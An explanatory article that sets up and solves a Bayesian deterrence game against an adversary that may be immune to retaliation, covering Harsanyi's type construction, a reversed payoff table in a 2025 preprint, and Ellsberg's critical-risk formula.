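# Deterring an adversary that may be immune to retaliation: setting up and solving the Bayesian game

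## The deterrence game and the problem of an unknown adversary

Deterrence is the effort to prevent an attack by making a would-be attacker expect to lose from it. In deterrence by threat of punishment, one party (the deterrer) announces that it will strike back if the other party (the adversary) attacks, and hopes that the prospect of retaliation outweighs whatever the adversary stands to gain. The threat works only by influencing the adversary's calculation, so it can fail if the adversary doubts that the deterrer would strike back, or believes the threat but does not much care. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can set out that calculation exactly. Since 1967 it has also had a method for analyzing cases where the deterrer does not know whether its adversary would care about retaliation.

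Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Perfect Deterrence*, trace the modern theory to the years just after Hiroshima, when Bernard Brodie argued that the chief purpose of armed forces had changed from winning wars to averting them. In what they call classical deterrence theory, one state deters another if it could absorb a first strike and still have enough weapons left to inflict casualties that the attacker would find unacceptable. They summarise the theory with a model of a missile war in which a state's decision to attack depends only on the cost of attacking. Classical theorists also treated states as alike in their concerns and motives. If every state minds destruction to about the same degree, a deterrer can count the weapons on both sides without considering who its adversary is.

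### The threat as a payoff matrix

Most classical theorists pictured a confrontation as a game of Chicken. Two drivers race toward each other, and the first to swerve loses face, but if neither swerves, both fare far worse. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, assign numerical payoffs to a deterrence version of Chicken. Vonk (2026), in the Leiden doctoral thesis *From inference to influence*, uses the same payoffs for an adversary with no protection against retaliation, here called the exposed adversary.

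| | Adversary attacks | Adversary holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrer retaliates | −1000, −1000 | 1, −1 |
| Deterrer bluffs | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each row is an action of the deterrer, and each column is an action of the adversary. The first number in each cell is the deterrer's payoff and the second is the adversary's. If the adversary attacks and the deterrer retaliates, each loses 1,000, which represents catastrophe. If the adversary attacks and the deterrer was bluffing, the adversary gains 1 and the deterrer loses 1. If the adversary holds back when the threat is real, it has given way, so it loses 1 and the deterrer gains 1. If the adversary holds back when the deterrer is bluffing, nothing changes and both get 0.

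"Retaliate" means that the deterrer has resolved to follow through, whether or not the occasion arises. This is why "retaliates" and "holds back" can appear in the same cell even though neither side has used force. Vonk and colleagues do not count issuing the threat as a decision. The deterrer decides whether it will follow through, and because it settles this without waiting for the adversary's move, they treat the two choices as simultaneous. The game would be different if the deterrer could see the adversary's move before deciding.

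The payoffs represent preferences, including preferences between risks, as Slantchev (2014) explains in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on coercion between states. They are not sums of money or amounts of happiness. A rational player chooses the option with the highest expected payoff, which is the sum of each possible outcome's payoff multiplied by its probability. The −1000 therefore reflects how much risk of catastrophe the deterrer will accept. Suppose it could either give way for certain, at −1, or take a gamble that ends in catastrophe with some small probability and otherwise in victory, at 1. It would gamble only if the chance of catastrophe were below 2 in 1,001, or about 1 in 500. For a deterrer willing to run larger risks, the loss from catastrophe would have to be smaller.

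### Best responses and equilibria

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what a player expects the other to do. If the adversary expects retaliation, attacking yields −1000 and holding back yields −1, so it holds back. If it expects a bluff, attacking yields 1 and holding back yields 0, so it attacks. For the deterrer facing an attack, retaliating yields −1000 and bluffing yields −1, so bluffing is better. If the adversary holds back, being resolved to retaliate yields 1 and bluffing yields 0, so resolve is better.

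Neither player has a dominant action, meaning one that is best whatever the other does. If retaliation did not harm the adversary, so that its payoff was 0 instead of −1000, attacking would become its dominant action. It would then get more from attacking than from holding back, whichever action the deterrer chose (0 rather than −1, or 1 rather than 0).

A Nash equilibrium, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices, one for each player, in which every choice is a best response to the others. No player can do better by changing its own choice alone. In a matrix this small, one can simply test each cell:

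- Retaliate and attack: not an equilibrium. Either player would cut its loss from 1,000 to 1 by switching.
- Bluff and hold back: not an equilibrium. The adversary would gain by attacking, and the deterrer by making its threat real.
- Retaliate and hold back: an equilibrium. The deterrer would drop from 1 to 0 by bluffing, the adversary from −1 to −1000 by attacking.
- Bluff and attack: an equilibrium. The deterrer would drop from −1 to −1000 by retaliating, the adversary from 1 to 0 by holding back.

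Deterrence can succeed or fail in this game, and either result is stable once the players expect it. The payoffs favour neither result, because the matrix is symmetrical between the two players. The outcome depends on what each side believes the other will do, which is why deterrers care so much about looking resolute.

Both of these equilibria are in pure strategies, meaning each player picks one action for certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* defines a mixed strategy as a probability for each available action. If the deterrer retaliates with probability 1 in 100, the adversary's expected payoff is 0.01 × (−1000) + 0.99 × 1 = −9.01 from attacking and −0.01 from holding back. Even a 1 percent chance of retaliation deters this adversary, because the punishment is so large. The game also has one equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which the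 deterrer retaliates with probability 1 in 1,000 and the adversary attacks with the same probability. Each player then expects a payoff of −0.001 from either action, so neither has a reason to change.

### When retaliation might not hurt

Every step above used the adversary's payoffs as well as the deterrer's. The deterrer could predict that a real threat would make the adversary hold back only because it knew the adversary preferred −1 to −1000. Without this knowledge, the reasoning fails at its first step. As Slantchev puts it, a player that does not know another's payoffs cannot work out the other's best strategy, and therefore cannot work out its own.

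Whether a state should threaten can depend on payoffs that only its adversary knows. In *Cuban Missile Crisis*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Georgia, the United States chooses whether to threaten, and the Soviet Union then chooses whether to withdraw or defy. "Soft" Soviet leaders get −4 from withdrawing and −8 from defying. They would withdraw, so the United States should threaten. "Hardline" leaders get −8 from withdrawing and −4 from defying. They would defy, so the United States should not threaten, because it would get −10 instead of the −2 it gets by staying silent. The American payoffs are the same in both versions.

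The doubtful number in the deterrence game is the adversary's −1000, because its actual loss might be far smaller for several reasons. The adversary may have defences that stop most of what the deterrer sends back. According to Zagare and Kilgour, most classical deterrence theorists in the United States opposed the Reagan administration's Strategic Defense Initiative and other missile defences because they thought effective defences make conflict more likely. The deterrer may also have no target for retaliation, either because the adversary is a group that holds no territory or because its saboteurs leave no trace of who sent them.

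Alternatively, the adversary may not mind the loss. Slantchev rejects the label "irrational" for such an adversary, because rationality in game theory requires only that preferences be complete and free of contradiction, whatever their content. On that definition, even a suicide bomber can be rational. An adversary that is indifferent to destruction is therefore an ordinary player with unusual payoffs, and a deterrer has to take it into account.

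The analysis has to keep the two possible adversaries separate rather than average their payoffs. Suppose the deterrer thinks the adversary is equally likely to lose 1,000 from retaliation or to lose nothing. The average loss is 500, and an adversary with −500 in that cell would hold back against a real threat. But the actual adversary either loses 1,000 and holds back or loses nothing and attacks, so a deterrer that plans for the average is wrong half the time.

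### Harsanyi's construction

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, worked out how to analyse games in which players do not know each other's payoffs. He began with why earlier theorists had made so little headway. A player who does not know its opponent's payoffs must form a belief about them, a belief about what the opponent believes about the player's own payoffs, a belief about what the opponent thinks the player believes, and so on forever. Writing down all these beliefs would require an endless series of probability distributions over probability distributions.

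Harsanyi replaced the intractable game with an equivalent one that existing theory could handle. The analyst first lists the possible versions of each player, which Harsanyi called types. A type includes all of a player's private information that matters to the game, both its payoffs and its beliefs about the others. In the deterrence game the adversary has two types, an exposed one and a protected one that retaliation barely hurts. The deterrer has a single type because it has no private information. The analyst then adds a first move in which an imaginary player, Nature, draws the types at random. Every player knows the probabilities, called the common prior, but sees only its own type. Real enemies might not agree on those probabilities. Here the prior is a single number, p, the probability that the adversary is exposed, so the adversary is protected with probability 1 − p.

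A card game works the same way. Players do not know each other's hands, but they all know the deck and the rules of the deal, so they can reason about what the others may hold. Harsanyi turned incomplete information, where players do not know the rules or payoffs of their own game, into imperfect information, where they know the rules but did not see an earlier move. The lottery that assigns the types need not be a real event. Harsanyi also described the players as drawn at random from a hypothetical population that contains all the types. This description suits a deterrer that does not know which of a pool of possible attackers it will face.

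The device covers all the doubts about retaliation listed above. Harsanyi distinguished ignorance of an action's physical results, of how much a player values those results, and of which actions are available, and showed that each can be expressed as ignorance about payoffs. Missile defence and a missing address change what retaliation physically does, and indifference changes how much the adversary minds it, so each doubt becomes uncertainty about the payoff in the same cell.

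According to the biographical entry *Harsanyi, John Charles*, Harsanyi and other prominent game theorists were consultants to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1966 to 1968, under a contract with the Princeton firm Mathematica. Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns worked for the same agency on disarmament talks. In their model, as the bookseller Blackwell's describes it, players do not know which game they are in and must learn from what the others do. Slantchev goes further and credits the breakthrough to government-financed research on how to analyse Soviet behaviour. Harsanyi's paper fits that account only loosely. Harsanyi read a first version at a Princeton conference in April 1965, before the consultancy began, and acknowledged grants from the National Science Foundation and the Ford Foundation, not from the agency. But Harsanyi also thanked Aumann and Maschler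 for discussions and was still revising in June 1967, so the theory and the arms-control work at least developed at the same time and partly among the same people. Harsanyi took up the subject again in the Nobel lecture of December 1994, *Games with Incomplete Information*.

A strategy assigns an action, or a mixture of actions, to each type a player might be. The adversary knows its own type, but its strategy must cover both types because the deterrer cannot tell them apart and has to weigh what each would do. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no type can gain by changing what it does, given its beliefs and the other players' strategies. Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II* proves that these equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the game with the lottery.

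In symbols, let player i have type tᵢ and face player j, whose equilibrium plan sⱼ* gives the action sⱼ*(tⱼ) when its type is tⱼ. Then player i's own plan must choose, for every type tᵢ, an action aᵢ that maximises

Σ P(tⱼ | tᵢ) × uᵢ(aᵢ, sⱼ*(tⱼ); tᵢ, tⱼ), with the sum running over every type tⱼ of the other player.

Here P(tⱼ | tᵢ) is the probability that player i, knowing its own type, assigns to the other player being type tⱼ, and uᵢ is player i's payoff, which may depend on both types. The definitions printed in Vonk and colleagues and in Vonk's thesis omit the summation sign, but it is needed to combine the payoffs against each possible type of opponent into one expected payoff.

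The deterrer's expected payoff from retaliating is p times its payoff against the exposed type's planned action, plus 1 − p times its payoff against the protected type's planned action. It calculates its expected payoff from bluffing in the same way. The deterrer has only one type, so the adversary doesn't need to average over types. Each type of adversary compares its payoffs from attacking and holding back, given what it expects the deterrer to do.

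## Writing the payoffs as one matrix per type

To solve the deterrer's problem, an analyst lists the actions, decides which cells of the payoff matrix depend on the adversary's type, fills in one matrix per type, and writes each type's prior probability above its matrix. Vonk advises first settling who the players are, what options they have and how their choices affect one another. With two players, two actions and two types, the steps take a few minutes, but a mistake in any of them can completely change the answer, as happened in the 2025 preprint that introduced this game.

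### From one matrix to two

The actions are the same as in the Chicken game above. Every matrix needs the same rows because the deterrer picks a row without knowing which matrix applies. The adversary knows its type, so one type could in principle have an option that the other lacks. Harsanyi handled this by keeping the option in both matrices and, for the type that lacks it, entering a payoff so low that this type never chooses it.

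Whether the adversary is protected or exposed can change the players' payoffs in only one of the four cells, the one where an attack meets retaliation. If the deterrer is bluffing, no retaliation comes, so both cells in that row stay the same. If the deterrer would retaliate but the adversary holds back, there is nothing to retaliate against, so that cell stays the same too.

In Zagare and Kilgour's Rudimentary Asymmetric Deterrence Game, the defending state is either Hard or Soft, and the two types differ only in how they value open conflict. A Hard defender prefers conflict to conceding, and a Soft one prefers conceding. There the attacker is unsure of the defender's type, whereas in the game here the defender is unsure of the attacker's. In either game, if the private information affects the value of only one outcome, the analyst can keep the payoffs for all other outcomes the same across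 the types' matrices.

Vonk's thesis has these two matrices, with the deterrer's payoff first in each cell:

| Exposed adversary, probability 1/4 | Adversary attacks | Adversary holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrer retaliates | −1000, −1000 | 1, −1 |
| Deterrer bluffs | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

| Protected adversary, probability 3/4 | Adversary attacks | Adversary holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrer retaliates | −1, 0 | 1, −1 |
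| Deterrer bluffs | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The adversary's payoff becomes 0 because retaliation cancels the 1 that the protected adversary would have gained from its attack and does no further damage. The deterrer's payoff in that cell also changes, from −1000 to −1, and this needs more justification than Vonk gives it. One reading is that retaliation against an exposed adversary starts an escalating war that ruins both sides, whereas retaliation against a protected one has no effect and the conflict ends. That fits a saboteur who cannot be located. It fits a state behind missile defences less well, because the defences do not weaken the state's own weapons, and it could respond to retaliation as forcefully as an exposed state could. An analyst modelling such a state might change the adversary's payoff to 0 and leave the deterrer's at −1000, which would make retaliation far less attractive to a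 deterrer that thinks protection is likely.

The deterrer's −1 is also its payoff when it is attacked and does nothing, so retaliating against a protected adversary adds no loss beyond the damage from the attack. Let k be the extra loss from wasted retaliation. In these matrices k = 0, although real strikes use up weapons and money and may drive away allies.

The last step is to write each type's prior probability above its matrix, p = 1/4 for the exposed type and 1 − p = 3/4 for the protected type. The adversary also needs this prior, to predict how the deterrer will weigh the two matrices. Harsanyi's method therefore assumes that all players share the same prior, which *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025) calls the common prior hypothesis. The value of 1/4 is an illustration, not an estimate for any real adversary. In an application, someone would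 have to elicit the prior and the payoffs from experts, and Vonk describes obtaining such probabilities as challenging.

If the deterrer also had private information, the analyst would need one matrix for each combination of types. Two types on each side would make four matrices, with a probability above each. Huang and Zhu (2018) use a model with private information on both sides for cyber defence, where the defender can plant decoy files and machines that leave the attacker unsure what it is attacking.

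### A published table with its numbers reversed

Vonk and colleagues printed the one-type matrix correctly in their preprint of April 2025. The two-type table a few pages later has the payoffs the wrong way round in four of its eight cells:

| | Exposed: attacks | Exposed: holds back | Protected: attacks | Protected: holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrer retaliates | −1000, −1000 | −1, 1 | −1, 0 | −1, 1 |
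| Deterrer bluffs | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

If we read the deterrer's payoff first, as in the preprint's one-type matrix, bluffing is dominant for the deterrer. When attacked, the deterrer gets 1 from bluffing and −1000 or −1 from retaliating. When the adversary holds back, the deterrer gets 0 from bluffing and −1 from retaliating. Holding back is also dominant for the adversary. Against a deterrer that retaliates, holding back gives an exposed adversary 1 instead of −1000 and a protected one 1 instead of 0. Against a deterrer that bluffs, it gives both types 0 instead of −1.

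The preprint therefore reports a single equilibrium, in which both types hold back and the deterrer bluffs. This follows from the printed numbers and holds for any prior, since neither player's best action depends on the type or on what the other does. But it makes no sense as a result about deterrence, because the adversary has no wish to attack in the first place.

The table is still wrong if the pairs are read with the adversary's payoff first. That order corrects the four reversed cells, but it gives the protected adversary −1 and the deterrer 0 when an attack meets retaliation. The reported equilibrium would also fail, because either type could gain 1 by attacking a deterrer that bluffs. Since the equilibrium fits only the faulty reading, the table seems to have been wrong before anyone solved the game.

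In the thesis, Vonk swapped the two numbers in each of the four cells and reported two pure-strategy equilibria, which the next section derives. In one, the deterrer retaliates, the exposed type holds back and the protected type attacks. In the other, the deterrer bluffs and both types attack. With this correction, the protected adversary attacks in both equilibria, whereas the uncorrected game had no attacks.

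As of July 2025, the preprint had only one version, which Vonk and colleagues had submitted on 16 April. Vonk's thesis, defended on 26 March 2026, lists the paper only as a preprint. According to the thesis, one of its component papers was still under peer review, and this must be the one, since all the others had appeared in journals or conference proceedings. Vonk, Gonzalez-Soto and Kononova have since published it in *Artificial Intelligence Review*, with an abstract that now describes the paper as surveying its key concepts. The correction could have reached the journal in that time, but the dates don't prove that it did. Readers of the journal article can check the cell where the deterrer bluffs and the adversary attacks. The entry should be −1, 1, and if it is 1, −1, the table is the old one.

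### Checking the matrices before solving them

A reversed pair of payoffs is easy to miss because each number looks plausible by itself. Three comparisons, each among one player's payoffs, reveal the mistake without equilibrium analysis.

| Check | Corrected matrices | April 2025 matrices |
|---|---|---|
| An unanswered attack pays the adversary | 1 for attacking, 0 for holding back | −1 for attacking, 0 for holding back |
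| Retaliation hurts only the exposed attacker badly | Exposed falls from 1 to −1000, protected from 1 to 0 | Exposed falls from −1 to −1000, protected rises from −1 to 0 |
| A bluffing deterrer prefers no attack | 0 without an attack, −1 with one | 0 without an attack, 1 with one |

The 2025 numbers fail all three checks. An unanswered attack harms the attacker and benefits its victim, and a protected attacker does better if the deterrer retaliates than if it does nothing. An attack should also harm the deterrer in the row where it retaliates. In the corrected matrices it does, since the deterrer gets 1 if the adversary holds back and −1000 or −1 if the adversary attacks.

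A further check is to compare the cells that the type should not affect, which ought to be identical in every matrix and in the one-type game that the analyst started from. In the preprint, the two type matrices agree in all three of these cells, so comparing them with each other would not have revealed the error. Comparing either one with the preprint's one-type matrix shows the reversal.

It also helps to give each player its own table, so that each cell holds one number and readers can't mix up the order of a pair. Vonk does this later in the thesis, in an example where the players are unsure which of two causal diagrams describes their game. The payoffs there are the same as in the corrected matrices, with the deterrer's table on the left and the adversary's on the right.

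All of these checks depend only on the order of the payoffs, so they also apply to deterrence games with different numbers. An analyst may have a reason to break one of them, for instance to model a government that would welcome an attack as a pretext for war, but should do so deliberately and write the reason next to the table.

### The same game as a single matrix

Two matrices with probabilities above them describe the game compactly, but standard methods for solving two-player games use a single matrix. To build one, the analyst replaces the adversary's two actions with its four possible plans, each of which specifies one action for the exposed type and one for the protected type. The payoffs in each cell are averages across the two original matrices, weighted by the prior.

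Under the plan in which the exposed type holds back and the protected type attacks, the deterrer's expected payoff is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5 if it retaliates and 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.75 if it bluffs. The same calculation for the other plans, and for the adversary, gives the whole matrix. Each column heading lists the exposed type's action and then the protected type's, and the deterrer's payoff again comes first in each cell.

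| p = 1/4 | Hold / hold | Hold / attack | Attack / hold | Attack / attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrer retaliates | 1, −1 | −0.5, −0.25 | −249.25, −250.75 | −250.75, −250 |
| Deterrer bluffs | 0, 0 | −0.75, 0.75 | −0.25, 0.25 | −1, 1 |

The large numbers all come from the 1/4 chance of a loss of 1,000 when an exposed adversary attacks a deterrer that retaliates. Retaliating beats bluffing by 1 in the first column and by 0.25 in the second, but it is worse by 249 in the third and by 249.75 in the fourth.

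The adversary's averages lead to the right choices, even though an actual adversary knows its type. Each type's action affects only that type's share of the average, so if both types have positive probability, a plan maximises the average only if it is best for each type separately. In the top row, for example, switching the protected type from holding back to attacking raises that type's payoff from −1 to 0. The average rises by 0.75 × 1 whatever the exposed type does, from −1 to −0.25 if the exposed type holds back and from −250.75 to −250 if it attacks.

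An analyst who keeps only the first and last columns makes the mistake described earlier of averaging the two types into one adversary. Correcting it requires the middle columns, where the two types behave differently.

A reader cannot see where the numbers in the single matrix came from. For example, −249.25 combines the payoffs from a catastrophe and a successful threat, weighted by the prior, but the cell shows only the total. If the prior changes, the analyst must recalculate most of the cells, whereas in the two-matrix version only the headings change. Each additional type also doubles the number of columns in the single matrix.

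### Tree and graph

Neither layout displays what each player knows when it chooses. A game tree does. Vonk draws the one-type game as a tree in which the deterrer moves first and the adversary then moves without seeing what the deterrer chose. Putting Nature's draw of the type in front gives the tree for the two-type game:

```
Nature
  exposed (1/4)
    Deterrer {D}
      retaliates:  Adversary {E}   attacks → −1000, −1000
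                                   holds back → 1, −1
      bluffs:      Adversary {E}   attacks → −1, 1
                                   holds back → 0, 0
  protected (3/4)
    Deterrer {D}
      retaliates:  Adversary {P}   attacks → −1, 0
                                   holds back → 1, −1
      bluffs:      Adversary {P}   attacks → −1, 1
                                   holds back → 0, 0
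```

The letters in braces mark information sets, which are groups of points in the tree that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. The deterrer does not know the adversary's type, so it has one set, D, that spans both branches, and it must take the same action, or the same mixture of actions, in both. The adversary knows its type but not whether the deterrer is bluffing, so it has a separate set for each type, E and P. The order of moves in the tree does not represent an order in time, so with suitable information sets the tree could show the adversary's move first and the game would be the same.

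A tree is the best form for questions about timing. To model a deterrer that waits to see whether an attack comes, the analyst puts the adversary's choice before the deterrer's and splits D into two information sets, one for seeing an attack and one for seeing none. The tree also shows whether any part of the game is a subgame, which players could treat as a game in its own right. By Vonk's definition, a subgame cannot cut through an information set. Every information set here contains two points on different branches, so the only subgame is the whole game. Examining subgames therefore cannot rule out empty threats unless a player can observe something.

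The graph form leaves out the individual actions and shows only what depends on what. Vonk's version of the two-type game has a node for each player's decision, a node for each player's payoff and a node T for the type. With the deterrer ignorant of the type and the adversary informed, the arrows are:

- from the type to the adversary's decision, and to both payoffs
- from the deterrer's decision to both payoffs
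- from the adversary's decision to both payoffs

An arrow into a payoff means that the payoff depends on the node at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a decision means that the player knows the value of that node when choosing. The deterrer's choice is difficult because it doesn't know the adversary's type, so no arrow runs from the type to its decision. Perfect intelligence about the adversary would add that arrow. If the deterrer chose after seeing whether the adversary attacked, the diagram would need an arrow from the adversary's decision to the deterrer's.

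The graph does not include the numbers, so the analyst has to attach the prior and the payoff tables separately. But it stays small. A third type would increase the tree's endings from 8 to 12, while the graph would still have five nodes. Such graphs, called multi-agent influence diagrams, began as a way to represent and solve games efficiently, according to *Reasoning about causality in games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023). The arrows show which information matters to a decision, so the analyst can often delete some of them before looking for an equilibrium. The paper also shows that a diagram often contains more subgames than the matching tree, which excludes more empty threats and makes equilibria easier to compute. Those gains matter in games with many variables. For this game, the graph is mostly useful for agreeing on the structure before debating payoffs.

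Drawing the type as a chance node also assumes that the adversary does not choose it. Vonk warns that modellers often treat a deterrer's capability as a matter of chance, when it is really a decision if the deterrer can choose to improve it. Similarly, if the adversary can build shelters or missile defences in response to the threat, Nature has not fixed its type beforehand, and the graph needs another decision node.

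### Should unused resolve pay?

The tree also shows an oddity in the payoffs. Under each type, it has two endings in which the adversary holds back and nobody fires. These endings differ only in what the deterrer would have done, yet the payoffs are 1 and −1 if the deterrer was resolved to retaliate and 0 and 0 if it was bluffing. Zagare and Kilgour's game has a single status quo outcome instead, with one payoff for the attacker and one for the defender.

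The payoff of 1 comes from Chicken, where spectators can see who swerved. Deterrence can be similar when the adversary has to back down in public, but then a successful bluff should earn the same payoff, because the audience sees the adversary retreat in either case and cannot see what the deterrer intended. Real resolve can earn a better reputation than a bluff only if something makes it visible, such as forces on alert or orders that subordinates have already received. These preparations cost money, which might push the payoff below 0. They would also let the adversary see the deterrer's choice before making its own, which violates the assumption that the two choose simultaneously.

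A deterrer might legitimately care about meaning what it says for its own sake. That preference would explain the deterrer's payoff of 1 but not the adversary's −1, because an adversary that never learned of the deterrer's resolve has no obvious reason to mind it.

Both numbers influence the solution. When the protected adversary expects retaliation, it prefers attacking, which gives it 0, to holding back, which gives it −1. If holding back also gave it 0, it would be indifferent. When only the protected type attacks, the deterrer's margin of 0.25 in favour of retaliating is the 1/4 chance of an exposed adversary multiplied by the payoff of 1. Without that payoff, the margin would be zero and the deterrer would have no positive reason to be resolved.

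## Solving the game type by type

To find every equilibrium of the corrected game, we start with the adversary. It knows which matrix applies, so it is unsure only of whether the deterrer will retaliate. The deterrer retaliates with probability r. We find each adversary type's best response to r, then check which values of r are best for the deterrer given those responses.

Vonk describes the method as verifying that the deterrer maximises its expected payoff under the prior while each type of adversary maximises its own payoff. This check can confirm a proposed equilibrium but does not find others, and the thesis lists only two of the game's three equilibria.

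### Step 1: the protected type

Attacking is the protected type's dominant action. It yields 0 rather than −1 if the deterrer retaliates, and 1 rather than 0 if the deterrer bluffs. This type therefore attacks in every equilibrium, whatever the value of r.

It helps to look for dominant actions first. Holding back is dominated for the protected type, which eliminates two of the adversary's four possible plans. All that remains to be determined about the adversary is what the exposed type does.

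### Step 2: the exposed type

The exposed type has no dominant action, so its choice depends on r. Its expected payoffs are:

- from attacking: r × (−1000) + (1 − r) × 1 = 1 − 1001r
- from holding back: r × (−1) + (1 − r) × 0 = −r

The exposed type's payoff is 1 − 1000r higher if it attacks than if it holds back, so it attacks if r is below 1/1000, holds back if r is above 1/1000, and is indifferent if r equals 1/1000.

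A shortcut gives the same threshold. By attacking instead of holding back, the exposed type gains 1 if the deterrer is bluffing (a payoff of 1 rather than 0) and loses 999 if the deterrer retaliates (−1000 rather than −1). The threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, 1/(1 + 999).

The threshold rises as the adversary becomes less exposed to retaliation. If retaliation left it with −L instead of −1000, the same algebra would give a threshold of 1/L. Defences that cut its loss from 1,000 to 10 would therefore raise the threshold from 0.1 percent to 10 percent. At a loss of 1, the threshold is 100 percent, and even certain retaliation would only make the adversary indifferent. No probability of retaliation would deter the protected type, which loses nothing.

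### Ellsberg's critical risk

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked out thresholds of this kind as a young economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called the threshold the "critical risk" and applied it to a Soviet decision whether to launch a nuclear first strike. Soviet leaders could strike or wait. If they waited, the United States might strike first, with a probability that they put at q. Ellsberg labelled their payoffs v₁₁ if neither side struck, v₂₁ if they struck first, and v₁₂ if the United States did. Waiting was then worth (1 − q)v₁₁ + q·v₁₂ and striking was worth v₂₁. The two are equal when

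q = (v₁₁ − v₂₁) / (v₁₁ − v₁₂).

This is the shortcut from step 2 again, a gain divided by the sum of a gain and a loss, but the risk has the opposite effect. In the deterrence game, the adversary risks retaliation by attacking, so a high risk holds it back. The Soviet Union in Ellsberg's problem risked an American strike if it waited, so a high risk would push it to attack. A higher critical risk was therefore better for the United States, because Soviet leaders would need to be surer of an American attack before they launched their own.

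Ellsberg used the formula to judge weapons programmes. In the paper, he works through a plan to put medium-range missiles in Europe, at fixed sites with little protection. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that Soviet leaders valued peace at 0, striking first at −60 and suffering an American first strike at −100. Their critical risk would be 60 percent. The European missiles would make an American first strike much worse for them, say −150. But Soviet forces could destroy most of the missiles on the ground, so the payoff from striking first might fall only to −62. The critical risk would then drop to about 41 percent, making a Soviet attack easier to provoke. Ellsberg added that the missiles would also make an American first strike more tempting, which could raise the Soviet estimate of q. Submarines, airborne bombers and mobile missiles had the opposite effect, because a surprise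 attack could not easily destroy them.

The paper grew out of a public lecture that Ellsberg gave in Boston in March 1959. The Harvard Crimson's *Atomic War Possible In Spite of Danger, Ellsberg Asserts* described the lecture as a challenge to the near-universal assumption that either side would regard starting a nuclear war as suicide. Ellsberg treated the Soviet payoffs as American estimates that were not fully certain, but the paper had no types and no prior, so its formula did not account for this uncertainty.

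*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), the printed version of another lecture in the series, deals with threats that work in the same direction as the deterrer's. A victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and a threatener chooses whether to punish or accept. One of its cases is a New York bank teller who handed over $3,420 after receiving a note from an elderly woman threatening to throw acid. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion* assigns the teller a damage of 0 from refusing without punishment, 20 from paying and 100 from the acid. Refusing saves 20 if the threat is empty and adds 80 to the damage if it is real, so the teller should pay if the chance of acid is above the critical risk of 20/(20 + 80), or one in five.

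Critical risk also helps explain why the same threat can work on one adversary and fail on another. In a draft for a discussion group, *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, Ellsberg (1970) compared the Cuban missile crisis with the American bombing of North Vietnam. In each case the United States had to make the opponent's perceived risk exceed its critical risk. Ellsberg judged that North Vietnam's critical risk was much higher than the Soviet Union's had been over Cuba, that its perceived risk was much lower, and that Washington could do little to change either. The Soviet Union could remove its missiles without endangering its regime. Many American officials thought that North Vietnam also had less at stake than the United States, but Ellsberg believed they were wrong, which in the terms used here means they had mistaken the adversary's type.

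### Step 3: the deterrer

The deterrer does not know which type it faces, so it has to weigh both matrices. The protected type attacks for certain. Let x be the probability that the exposed type attacks. The deterrer's expected payoffs are:

- from retaliating: p × [x × (−1000) + (1 − x) × 1] + (1 − p) × (−1)
- from bluffing: p × [x × (−1) + (1 − x) × 0] + (1 − p) × (−1)

The last term is the same in both lines, because an attack by the protected type costs the deterrer 1 whatever it does. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

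p × [(1 − x) × 1 − x × 999] = p(1 − 1000x).

Resolving to retaliate gives the deterrer a payoff 1 higher than bluffing if the exposed type holds back, and 999 lower if it attacks. Retaliating is therefore better when x is below 1/1000, and bluffing when x is above it. At p = 1/4, the formula gives the same margins as the single matrix in the previous section, which are 0.25 in favour of retaliating when x = 0 and 249.75 against it when x = 1.

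### Three equilibria

What remains is to find values of r and x that fit each other. There are three cases to try.

If r is above 1/1000, the exposed type holds back, so x = 0. The deterrer then strictly prefers to retaliate, so r = 1, which is indeed above 1/1000. If r is below 1/1000, the exposed type attacks, so x = 1. The deterrer then prefers to bluff, so r = 0, which also fits. If r is exactly 1/1000, the deterrer is mixing its two actions, and it will do so only if it is indifferent between them. That requires x = 1/1000, and the exposed type is willing to attack with that probability because it is indifferent too. No other combination is possible, so the game has exactly three equilibria. At p = 1/4 they look like this:

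| Equilibrium | Chance of retaliation, r | Chance that exposed type attacks, x | Deterrer's payoff | Exposed type's payoff | Protected type's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Bluffing | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 1/1000 | 1/1000 | −0.75025 | −0.001 | 0.999 |

The protected type attacks in all three equilibria. In the firm equilibrium, the deterrer suffers an attack three times out of four and retaliates every time, always against an adversary that retaliation does not hurt. In the remaining quarter of cases, the threat deters the exposed type and no one uses force.

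Vonk lists the firm and bluffing equilibria but omits the mixed one, although the thesis defines equilibrium in a way that allows mixed strategies. The mixed equilibrium has the same probabilities as the one in the original Chicken game. Adding a protected type that always attacks changes how often attacks occur, to slightly more than 75 percent of the time, but does not change the contest between the deterrer and the exposed type.

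### What the mixed equilibrium means

It is hard to picture a government choosing to retaliate with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and harder to see why it would choose that number. When r and x are both 1/1000, the deterrer gets the same payoff from either action, so it has no reason to prefer these odds to any others. These odds matter only because they keep the exposed type indifferent.

If catastrophe became ten times worse for the deterrer, −10,000 instead of −1000, the deterrer would still retaliate exactly as often in the mixed equilibrium, because r depends on the exposed type's payoffs, which have not changed. The exposed type would instead attack ten times less often, with probability 1 in 10,000.

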